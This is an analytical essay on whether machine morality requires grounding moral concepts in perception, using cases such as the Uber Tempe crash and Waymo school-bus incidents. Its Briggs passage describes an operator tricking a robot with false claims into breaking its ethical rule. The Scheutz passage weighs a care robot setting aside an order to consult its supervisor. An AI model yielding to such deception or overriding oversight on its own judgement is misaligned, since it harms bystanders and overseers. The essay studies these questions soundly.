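# Whether machine morality requires grounding moral concepts in perception

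## The argument that moral concepts must be grounded in perception

A robot ordered "do not harm a person" can follow the order only if it can tell when a person is nearby and when its next movement would hurt one. Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act within moral limits, long concentrated on which rules to give a machine and what it should do when they conflict. A smaller body of work concerns whether a machine first needs *perceptual grounding*, a dependable link between a concept and the sensory input the machine uses to tell whether the concept applies. Some writers conclude that this link is necessary for moral competence, the ability to reach morally appropriate judgements or actions because of the relevant considerations. Others reply that moral judgement requires an understanding that sorting sensor data cannot supply.

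A care-home robot that has been ordered not to harm anyone is carrying a pot of tea along a corridor. To obey, it has to recognise that the shape under the blanket in the wheelchair is a person, that the pot is hot enough to scald, and that the wheelchair is close enough for a spill to reach. The order contains none of this information. Greenberg (2020) made the same point in *Deciding Machines* about the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Before a machine can obey that clause, it has to determine what a human being is, how a human being comes to harm and what kinds of things cause that harm. Greenberg complained that image-labelling software could not pick out what matters morally in a scene, such as the minds that might suffer and the objects that endangered them.

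### Classifiers and the symbol grounding problem

The usual tool for this kind of recognition is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers usually build one by collecting, say, a hundred thousand photographs that people have labelled "person" or "no person", and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. For a new picture the program returns a score, and the engineers choose the score above which the robot acts as though a person were there. Lowering this threshold makes the robot miss fewer people but stop more often for objects such as coat stands. The labels matter as much as the threshold, because the classifier learns to copy them. Almost everybody agrees on which photographs show a person, but people agree less about what is cruel, so a classifier for "cruel" would copy the verdicts of whoever labelled its examples.

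A rulebook without any such tool has a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made famous. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, as opposed to the people who read its output. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads only to more characters. Similarly, a program might store the sentences "harm includes injury" and "a burn is an injury" and draw valid conclusions from them, yet have no way to connect them to the woman in the wheelchair. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents this as a difficulty for any system whose only material is text, though whether language models have overcome it is a separate dispute.

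Harnad's own answer was to build meaning from the bottom up. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes the steps. The senses first produce iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the pattern that an object casts on the sensory surface. The system then reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and all other symbols come from combining them. Someone who can pick out horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. On Harnad's account, most words never need a sensory category of their own, so a word like "unjust" might not need one either.

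*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's solution fails by its own standards. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey by Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues, treats the problem itself as ill-posed because it assumes that a mind starts with a ready-made system of symbols that must then be connected to the world. The survey also discusses a paper in which the roboticist Luc Steels announced that the problem had already been solved. The argument about moral machines does not depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires a dependable link between concept and input, and that link may exist whether or not it gives a symbol its meaning.

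### Thick and thin concepts

Moral concepts differ in how much of their content a camera could detect. Philosophers call concepts such as "wrong", "good" and "ought" thin, because they mainly evaluate. Concepts such as "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish" are thick. Applying them involves both evaluation and substantial description, according to Vayrynen (2016) in *Thick Ethical Concepts*. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, a man who calls a woman courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Purely descriptive concepts such as "red" and "water" carry no praise or blame.

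The difference between "wrong" and "cruel" matters in practice to an engineer. Forging a signature, leaving a child in a hot car and keeping silent about a friend's innocence are all wrong, but they share no appearance that a classifier could learn. For "cruel", a classifier can at least look for someone's suffering and whoever is causing it. But the descriptive part of such a concept may not settle the evaluation. Many writers, including several cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, believe that a thick concept can count for an action in one context and against it in another. Rudeness is a standard example. Philosophers also disagree about whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. If they can, a classifier could find the cases that fit the description, and another part of the system could evaluate them. Otherwise, nobody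 could write down the description on its own, and the classifier would have to learn a whole evaluative outlook along with it.

### The argument and its arithmetic

In the argument for grounding below, statements 1 and 2 are the premises, and 3 and 4 are supposed to follow from them.

1. A moral judgement about a case applies concepts to that case: this is a person, and that would harm her.
2. A machine that acts in the world meets a case only through its inputs.
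3. So the machine must tell from those inputs whether the concepts apply.
4. So the machine's perceptual reliability sets an upper limit on its moral reliability.

Perceptual errors compound when a moral judgement depends on several recognitions. Suppose that the tea-carrying robot gets each of its three recognitions (person, hot, within reach) right 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent. It gets all three right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. In roughly one case in seven, at least one recognition is wrong, and a flawless set of moral rules would not help. If a judgement rests on ten such recognitions, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. To get all three right in 95% of cases, the robot would need about 98.3% accuracy on each.

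Real errors are rarely independent. A dim corridor, for example, makes it harder both to see the person and to judge the distance. The robot perceives the whole situation correctly 95% of the time if the three errors always occur together, and 85% of the time if they never coincide. Dropping the independence assumption therefore changes the answer only within a fairly narrow range, and the bound still holds.

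A more serious qualification is that a robot can do the right thing by luck. If it mistakes a dressmaker's dummy for a resident and stops, its error hurts nobody. A robot that never moves will not scald anyone either. Engineers use this deliberately when they lower a threshold so that the errors are safe ones. Moral competence means reaching judgements because of the relevant facts, so the limit in statement 4 applies to those judgements and not to a simple count of harmless outcomes.

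The other qualification is that a machine's inputs need not be perceptions. A nurse can tell the robot that the pot is hot, and the robot can look up in a database which resident has agreed to have her door opened. The robot has to receive and interpret these inputs correctly, but it does not perceive the heat or the consent. Statement 2 therefore supports a conclusion about the reliability of all of a machine's information, however much of it comes through its cameras. To reach the stronger conclusion that a particular concept requires perception, one has to show that only sensing could supply the relevant fact.

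### Application, acquisition and identity

Writers on the subject often confuse three claims about perception. The *application claim* is that a machine needs perception to apply moral concepts to the cases it meets. The *acquisition claim* is that it needs perception to acquire or understand those concepts. The *identity claim* is that each moral concept is a perceptual category, so that having the concept means being able to sort what one sees. The argument above supports only the application claim, with the allowance just made for other sources of information.

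A law student can learn what perjury is from a definition, without ever having been in a courtroom. To find that a particular witness has committed it, she has to hear or read what the witness said. She therefore needs perception to apply the concept, but it played no special part in her learning it. A follower of Harnad will answer that the definition helped her only because she already understood "say", "false" and "promise", and that those words ultimately had to connect with experience. That may well be true, but it is a further premise, the one about the dictionary, and it would show only that the vocabulary as a whole needs a perceptual base, not that "perjury" needs one of its own.

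The identity claim is even harder to establish. Two video clips of a man lifting a bicycle from a rack and riding off could match frame for frame, even though he owns the bicycle in one and is stealing it in the other. A guard has to see the taking to stop the theft, so the application claim holds. But the clips look the same, so theft isn't defined by how a taking looks. The acquisition claim wouldn't establish the identity claim either. Children may need to live through many unfair games to learn what unfairness is, even if those games don't all share an appearance.

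The distinction matters because the application claim is very hard to deny of a machine that acts, and a reader who accepts it can easily feel committed to the rest. It also affects how engineers would teach a machine about harm. They could gather more labelled pictures of harm if harm were a perceptual category. But if perception supplies only some of the facts on which a judgement of harm depends, more pictures will help the machine get those facts right without solving the rest of the problem.

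### Briggs's soda cans

Gordon Briggs, then at Tufts University, gave the clearest defence of the application claim in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He objected that researchers were designing ethical reasoners on the assumption that someone or something would supply the high-level facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner, he wrote, would have to translate its low-level perceptions into the morally relevant details that the reasoner takes as input, and a mistake in that translation could make the robot behave unethically.

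To isolate the problem, he imagined a robot with a single rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower whose owner is absent, the robot refuses. The operator then tells it to stand in front of the tower and go straight ahead, and it knocks the cans over, because nobody programmed it to infer that moving forward would destroy what is in the way. Its designers add that inference. The operator then says that the robot's sensor is broken and the tower is actually green, and the robot drives into it because it accepts whatever people tell it. The designers make it trust its own sensors over what it hears. The operator then says that the former owner has given him the tower, and the robot knocks it down again.

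In a last attempt, the designers have the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after an unethical command. This stops the trickster, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest user who has forgotten which tower is which, because he can no longer explain his mistake. Briggs concluded that the robot must work out what people believe and intend. It must determine whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his command will topple the tower, and wants it carried out anyway.

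The scenario is invented, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Still, it counts against a simple reading of Briggs's premise. He starts from faulty input, yet the robot's camera works in every episode. The robot sees a red tower each time, but misjudges the consequence of a movement, the ownership of some cans or the honesty of a speaker.

### Moral-scene assessment

Greenberg's proposal, called moral-scene assessment, is that a machine should identify what is morally salient in a scene, beginning with the minds in it and the things that could hurt or help them, and then reason over possible harms. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, including Greenberg, developed the proposal further in *Designing robots that do no harm* (2023) and also called it "moral vision". Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes, and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts)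 connects those attributes to potential hazards. Vision also identifies the people present and their particular vulnerabilities, which the graph connects to the hazards so that the system can work out who is at risk from what.

The design does not support the identity claim, although the phrase "moral vision" suggests it. Hutler and colleagues state that dangerousness is an inference relating an attribute of an object to a vulnerability of a person, not an intrinsic property of the object. A hot teapot is dangerous to a resident with bare arms but not to the steel trolley it stands on, even though the heat is the same. Some harms they want the graph to cover, such as damage to a person's finances or reputation, have no location in the scene.

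They also acknowledge that a robot needs much more than the ability to find possible harms. A surgical robot has to treat the planned incision as acceptable and an accidentally nicked artery as a harm, although both damage the patient's body. Somebody also has to define what they call the robot's sphere of responsibility. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the fall. They leave some trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy, to democratic institutions. As of 2023 the system was still in development. The article is theoretical and reported no tests, so it is evidence about what such a system would need, but not about how well one works.

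### Bennett and Maruyama's grounded agent

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defend the acquisition claim outright. They argue that for an AI to treat ethics as its goal, it needs symbols grounded in the states of its own sensors and actuators. They class GPT-3, a text-trained language model prominent at the time, as a Chinese Room. The term comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man exchanging Chinese characters by following instructions, without knowing what any of them meant.

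Their formal specification starts with the set *S* of all situations and the set *R* of all responses. Some pairs (*s*, *r*) of a situation and a response are ethical, and these make up a set *D*. An agent could store *D* as a list and imitate it, but the list may be infinite, and the agent will eventually meet a situation that its list does not cover. Alternatively, it could hold a sentence *c* that is true of exactly the pairs in *D*, and use *c* to judge new cases. People cannot write *c* down, so they show the agent a sample of ethical responses. The agent then looks for the weakest sentence (the one that asserts least) that is necessary and sufficient to pick out the sample. If every acceptable injection in the sample was given on a Tuesday to a patient who had agreed, the agent prefers "the patient agreed" to "the patient agreed and it was Tuesday", because the first asserts less.

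The words in *c* get their content from links to stored fragments of experience, which Bennett and Maruyama, following the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, call perceptual symbols. The spoken word "horse", for example, calls up the sight and smell of horses. Since every word in the agent's language rests on such fragments, its concept of the ethical does too. This comes close to the identity claim, but in a very stretched form, because the situations in question include who is speaking to whom, the cultural setting and the agent's own memories. A definition that takes all of that into account may be built from perceptual symbols, but a system could not apply it from a camera image alone.

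The proposal's weak point is that the agent learns its moral standard from people who already have one, by learning what most of them would consider ethical. Its proponents acknowledge this, and observe that an agent whose education began in a criminal organisation might turn out badly. They leave open where normativity, the "ought" in a moral standard, comes from, but suggest that it may come from the top down and not from sensorimotor activity. Even a complete success would therefore produce only an accurate predictor of majority opinion whose words are tied to experience. Grounding the vocabulary does not settle whether the majority is right, which requires a judgement about what ought to be done. The agent is also still only a specification. To empathise as they describe, it would need drives resembling hunger and pain, which they concede seem very difficult to construct.

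### Perception as one component among several

Psychologists and roboticists who study moral competence as a whole give perception a smaller role. In an interview published by Brown University (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle listed four capacities that a morally competent human needs, at least some of which a robot would also need. These are knowing the community's norms, guiding one's behaviour by them, perceiving and evaluating other people's violations, and having the vocabulary to justify oneself or apologise. Only the third involves perception, and it also requires evaluation.

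Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts, tries to leave perception out of his account in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, but applying his rules still requires it. He begins with decision rules of the form "in situation *S*, do action *A*", and adds a check that *A* is not on a list of impermissible actions. He says he will not worry about the perceptual abilities a robot would need to notice that *S* is morally charged. However, a robot can apply such a rule only once it has recognised that it is in *S*, and the first of the nine open questions he closes with is how to detect a morally charged context.

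Scheutz's best example nonetheless supports the other side. A robot is looking after a largely immobile patient who has had a terrible night. It sees the pain in his face and offers to help him find a better position, and he asks for medication. The robot knows the drug would be safe, but it is obliged to consult a remote supervisor first, and the connection is down. The robot has perceived the relevant facts and still has to choose between its obligation and relieving the man's suffering. Scheutz expects a human carer to draw on empathy, a willingness to set strict orders aside, and the ability to justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. Seeing the patient's face more clearly would not contribute to any of these.

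These authors largely agree that a machine that acts has to recognise morally relevant features, the facts about a situation that count for or against an action. They disagree about how much more perception can contribute, and the answer probably varies from one concept to another. We can compare concepts by asking what the machine senses, what else it must know before the concept applies, and whether its errors arise in the sensing, in the further knowledge, or in the step from the facts to a verdict. In Briggs's room, the robot senses the colour and position of the cans. It also has to know who owns them, what happens when it drives forward and whether the operator is lying. All of its errors arise in that further knowledge, so a better camera would not have saved any of the towers.

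## A person in the road

People can usually be recognised by sight, whereas nobody can tell who owns a tower of soda cans by looking at it. People have a head, a trunk and limbs in a familiar arrangement, and engineers can collect as many labelled photographs of them as they like. "Person" is as close to a perceptual category as any morally important concept. The rule that a driverless car must not run anyone over is also simple. The case therefore gives a good idea of how much of the task remains once a machine can recognise people.

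### Winfield's robots and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment in which the machine did not have to recognise anyone. A small wheeled robot, A, had to cross an arena without falling into a hole. It was also supposed to stop a second robot, H, which stood in for a human and was heading for the same hole.

A's software contained what Winfield and his colleagues call a consequence engine. It simulated each of A's possible next actions and what H would do meanwhile, then scored the danger to both A and H from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). They illustrate the scoring with four actions.

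| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A collides with the human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself. In the table, it moves ahead and to the right, although standing still would have been safe for it.

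The real robot had more options. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half second, so each cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each, with each action being a drive to a different point on a grid.

A did not perceive the hole or the "human" with its own sensors. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A motion-tracking system located each robot by the reflective spheres on its plastic hat, and a laptop used those positions to run the simulation. A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid bumping into things at short range. The experimenters had therefore decided in advance which object counted as a human, and A would have tried to save another moving object if they had put H's hat on it.

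When alone, A avoided the hole every time. With H in the arena, A drove into H's way in every run, and H's own obstacle avoidance turned H aside. The experimenters then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it rescued both, and neither in the other 14. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, shows one of these failures and calls it "really great dithering". A's predictions did not favour either robot, so it tried to save both and arrived too late for each. Its successes usually came from small differences in the robots' starting positions or times, which made the danger to one of them show up first.

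The tracking system worked equally well in the failed runs, so these errors arose in the step from the facts to a verdict. But they don't show much, because a coin toss would probably have saved one robot in most runs, without better sensors or much ethics. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. They also did not claim that the robot was ethical in any sense that an ethicist would accept.

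### How the Tempe car classified Elaine Herzberg

An automated car on a public road has to detect people for itself. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her and where it had expected her to go.

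The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect an object, then classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Each class had typical goals. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The system combined the goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path, and if that path crossed the car's, the car would slow down or steer away.

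Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's previous positions and treated it as new. The system also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's way |
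| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

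Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right throughout. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to predict her path, it predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified her as a stationary unknown object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was in the way of that manoeuvre, and the system first registered an emergency.

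Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to hold back for one second in an emergency because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen the impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and struck the woman at 39 mph. Its human operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

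### Separating the failure to see from the assumption

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor faults on the trip. Perception failed because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The assumption about where people may be was separate from the classification error. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk, so even if it had classified her correctly, it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

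If the system had classified her correctly and consistently, it might have predicted her path from her movement despite the assumption. If it had kept misclassifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle but had retained her past positions, it would have had a record of something crossing the road at walking pace, which is a good reason to slow down whatever the thing is. The loss of her tracking history therefore did as much damage as the wrong labels, and it resulted from a decision about what data to keep, not from a failure to recognise a person.

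The NTSB's report is not quite consistent on this point. According to one passage, the system never classified her as a pedestrian *because* she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. If so, an assumption about where people walk affected what the system could recognise. The later analysis instead lists the wrong classification, the discarded history and the missing jaywalking goal as three separate reasons for the wrong prediction. This fits better with the report's description of the software, in which the classification came from the sensors and the goals came afterwards.

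The missing goal is odd because the company knew that people jaywalk. Its vehicle operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers while testing, and their training used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, along with signs directing people to the crosswalk. The software treated pedestrians as though they would cross only where they were supposed to, and even well-labelled photographs of pedestrians could not have corrected that error.

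Uber later changed its system so that it can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk, keeps an object's history when the label changes, and brakes hard even if it can only soften a crash. In the company's simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and stopped the car in time. Uber was testing its own product, however, and because the simulation included both better recognition and better assumptions, it cannot show whether either alone would have been enough.

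Some evidence suggests that fairly ordinary recognition would have been enough. The Volvo had a factory-fitted automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it during autonomous driving, partly because of radar interference. In Volvo's simulation, this system avoided hitting her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the result is optimistic, but it still counts in favour of grounding because a system that detects someone on a collision course and brakes doesn't need a theory about jaywalking.

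### Age, skin tone and lighting

A detector that works well on average may still miss some people much more often than others. Researchers have looked for such differences by age, gender and skin tone since at least 2019. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines how pedestrians' poses and objects that partly hide them affect the fairness of detection.

Suppose that one pedestrian in ten is a child, and that a detector finds 96% of adults but only 86% of children. Its overall detection rate would be 95% (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 86 = 95). A child would be three and a half times as likely as an adult to go undetected, but no one could tell this from the overall rate alone. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

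This kind of error is perceptual, and the remedy, as supporters of grounding would suggest, is more and better-labelled pictures of the people the detector misses. But people, not the detector, have to decide to count misses separately for children or for people with dark skin, and how large a difference in miss rates is acceptable.

Poor lighting affects some sensors more than others. In footage from the Tempe car's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. In similar footage from a separate dashboard camera, her shoes, which appear to be white, come into view first. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the dashboard footage. Radar detected Herzberg more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's footage, and lidar detected her soon after radar did. Both emit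 their own signals, so they do not depend on street lights. Adding sensors can make up for darkness, but in Tempe the additional sensors detected an object that the software could not classify.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has had a different problem in the last year or so. When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped.

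On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened its investigation with this document.

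Other cases followed the same pattern. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus with active signals would, in certain circumstances, set off again while the signals were still on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

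These cars probably detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it, and the one in Atlanta steered around it without touching it. But the rule also depends on the bus's signals, and it applies for as long as they are on. A bystander could not tell which of two faults made a car drive on after stopping. The car might have lost track of the flashing lights, which would be a perceptual failure. Or it might have detected them but treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops, checks the way and goes. The fault would then lie in the rule as programmed.

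One incident is known in more detail, and it fits neither description. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

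The query was about the exact fact the rule depends on, so the car's software evidently contained something like the right rule. The car also had a camera view of a bus with strobing lights in clear daylight, but it relied on a human's wrong answer, much as Briggs's robot accepted an operator's false statement that a red tower was green. The false input came from testimony, though a car with better vision might never have needed human help. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and the account does not explain why the assistant got it wrong.

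The software update did not end the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that investigators added another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, to their inquiry. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents. The Straits Times also quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

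Human drivers often break this rule too. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a single school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to humans, according to School Bus Fleet. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. These totals don't show whether humans or self-driving cars are worse, because they don't include how often each encountered a stopped bus. But they do suggest that a car would learn the rule badly by copying the traffic around it.

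### Mannequins, posters and people out of sight

The flashing lights are a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of the thing that matters. They stand in for the danger that a child may step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver cannot see her. The law requires drivers to respond to the lights because a driver who waits to see a child may see her too late to stop.

A human shape can also be present without a person. The NTSB describes how Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the circumstances of the Tempe crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The test is informative only because the car responds to the dummy as it would to a person, so it would not work with a detector that could reliably tell the two apart.

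Better sensing would solve part of this problem. Lidar can measure that a poster of a pedestrian on the side of a van is flat. A shop mannequin is solid, but it is cold and never moves. Someone asleep in a doorway barely moves either, and a person in a bulky carnival costume may not have a human outline. They are people, and the mannequin is not, because they are alive and can be hurt, and a car has to infer this from whatever signs it can detect. Braking for a mannequin is usually a much smaller mistake than failing to brake for a sleeping person, so conflicting signs favour a low threshold for braking, despite the false alarms that worried Uber. A car at least does not have to sort the people it detects by legal status, as a soldier does.

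No threshold helps with a person who is out of view. On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The weather was clear and the road dry, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. The regulator's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) does not focus on whether the car failed to detect the child.

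Even with perfect detection, a car's speed before a person appears can determine whether it hits them. Suppose a child appears five metres ahead of a car that detects the child perfectly, reacts instantly and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit of Uber's system in 2018. From 15 mph, the car stops in just over three metres. From 25 mph, it needs about nine, so it hits the child at roughly 17 mph.

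Choosing the lower speed requires knowing that children arrive at schools in the morning and run towards the gate, and that a parked SUV can hide one. Even in the case most favourable to grounding, then, the concept of a person has to include how likely people are to be where the sensors can't detect them or where, according to the signs, they shouldn't be. Those expectations still don't determine a speed. Almost any parked car could hide a child, and a car that crept past all of them would hardly be usable, so someone has to decide how much delay to accept to reduce a small risk to a child nobody has seen.

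## Pain in another creature

The car in Tempe had to detect where Elaine Herzberg was and predict where she was going. A machine that looks after people also has to recognise when they are in pain, which no sensor can measure directly. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with damage to the body, or resembling one that is. But a camera can record a grimace, which most people read easily, and researchers have found ways to score grimaces numerically. A supporter of grounding could reasonably hope that software will learn to recognise pain much as it recognises pedestrians.

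### Scoring pain from a face

The Facial Action Coding System breaks an expression down into numbered muscle movements, or action units. Decades of research have linked a few of them to pain, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*. People in pain tend to lower the brow (unit 4), tighten the muscles around the eyes (6 and 7), raise the middle of the face (9 and 10) and close their eyes (43). The Prkachin-Solomon index, or PSPI, combines these into a score of up to 16. A coder rates each unit from 0 to 5, except for eye closure, which is 0 or 1, and calculates:

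PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Suppose a patient lowers her brow (3), raises her cheeks (2), tightens her eyelids (4), wrinkles her nose (1), keeps her upper lip still (0) and shuts her eyes (1). Her score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. The formula uses only her facial movements, not what is wrong with her, so she might get a similar score just before a sneeze.

In 2010 a team from McGill University and the University of British Columbia published a similar scale for mice. They filmed mice before and after injecting them with dilute acetic acid, which makes the abdomen cramp, and cropped the bodies out of the stills. Experts on human facial pain compared the faces and settled on five signs: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ears pulled apart and back, and whiskers moved out of their usual position. A coder scores each sign 0, 1 or 2.

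Seven coders who did not know which mice had received the acid judged an average of 72% of the photographs correctly, and a coder with a year's experience judged 81% correctly. Accuracy rose above 97% with high-definition cameras. That gain came entirely from better pictures, as a supporter of grounding would predict.

Besides noting the resemblance to human grimaces, the team tested whether the scores tracked pain. Larger doses of a drug that inflames the bladder raised the scores, and morphine lowered them, although morphine alone did not change a healthy mouse's face. Damage to part of the insula, a brain region involved in the emotional side of human pain, weakened the pain face but left the cramps just as frequent. This suggests that the face reflects how bad the pain feels and not just the injury, though only four mice had the correct damage. However, mice with lasting nerve injuries,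 which researchers presume are painful, did not show the pain face, and mice that were asleep, grooming or ill showed some of its features.

### How well software reads the signs

Automated scoring works best on laboratory rodents, which sit in small, well-lit boxes and look much alike. *Faces of time*, a 2025 review, describes a 2018 program that learned from more than 5,700 images of mice and detected pain with 94% accuracy. A later program for rats found the relevant facial movements with 97% precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and 97% recall (the share of real movements that it found). A rat that turns its head can still be hard to score, and *PainSeeker*, a method published in 2025, aims to address this problem.

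In *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, Alnoud, Rios and colleagues (2026) injected the knees of mice with a chemical that destroys cartilage. Human scorers and a program called PainFace both gave these mice higher pain scores than mice injected with salt water on every day of testing up to day 14. This difference between the averages of groups of eight to ten mice might be enough for testing a drug, but it does not show whether a particular mouse needs a painkiller. Because the scorers and the software looked at the same four facial signs, their agreement is better evidence that the software copies people than that either is right about the pain.

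According to the 2026 review *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, facial changes often disappear within hours or about two days, before the pain does. If so, a calm face in the second week is very weak evidence that the animal is free of pain.

The results for people vary more. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, also from 2026, reports that one system graded pain from facial images with 90% accuracy on its test set. Another was tested on videos of volunteers whom researchers had hurt with heat, none of whom it had seen during training. It distinguished no pain from the strongest pain with only 73.2% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Software did better than human observers in two experiments described in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*. It distinguished real from faked pain 85% and 88% of the time, compared with 55% and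 49% for the observers.

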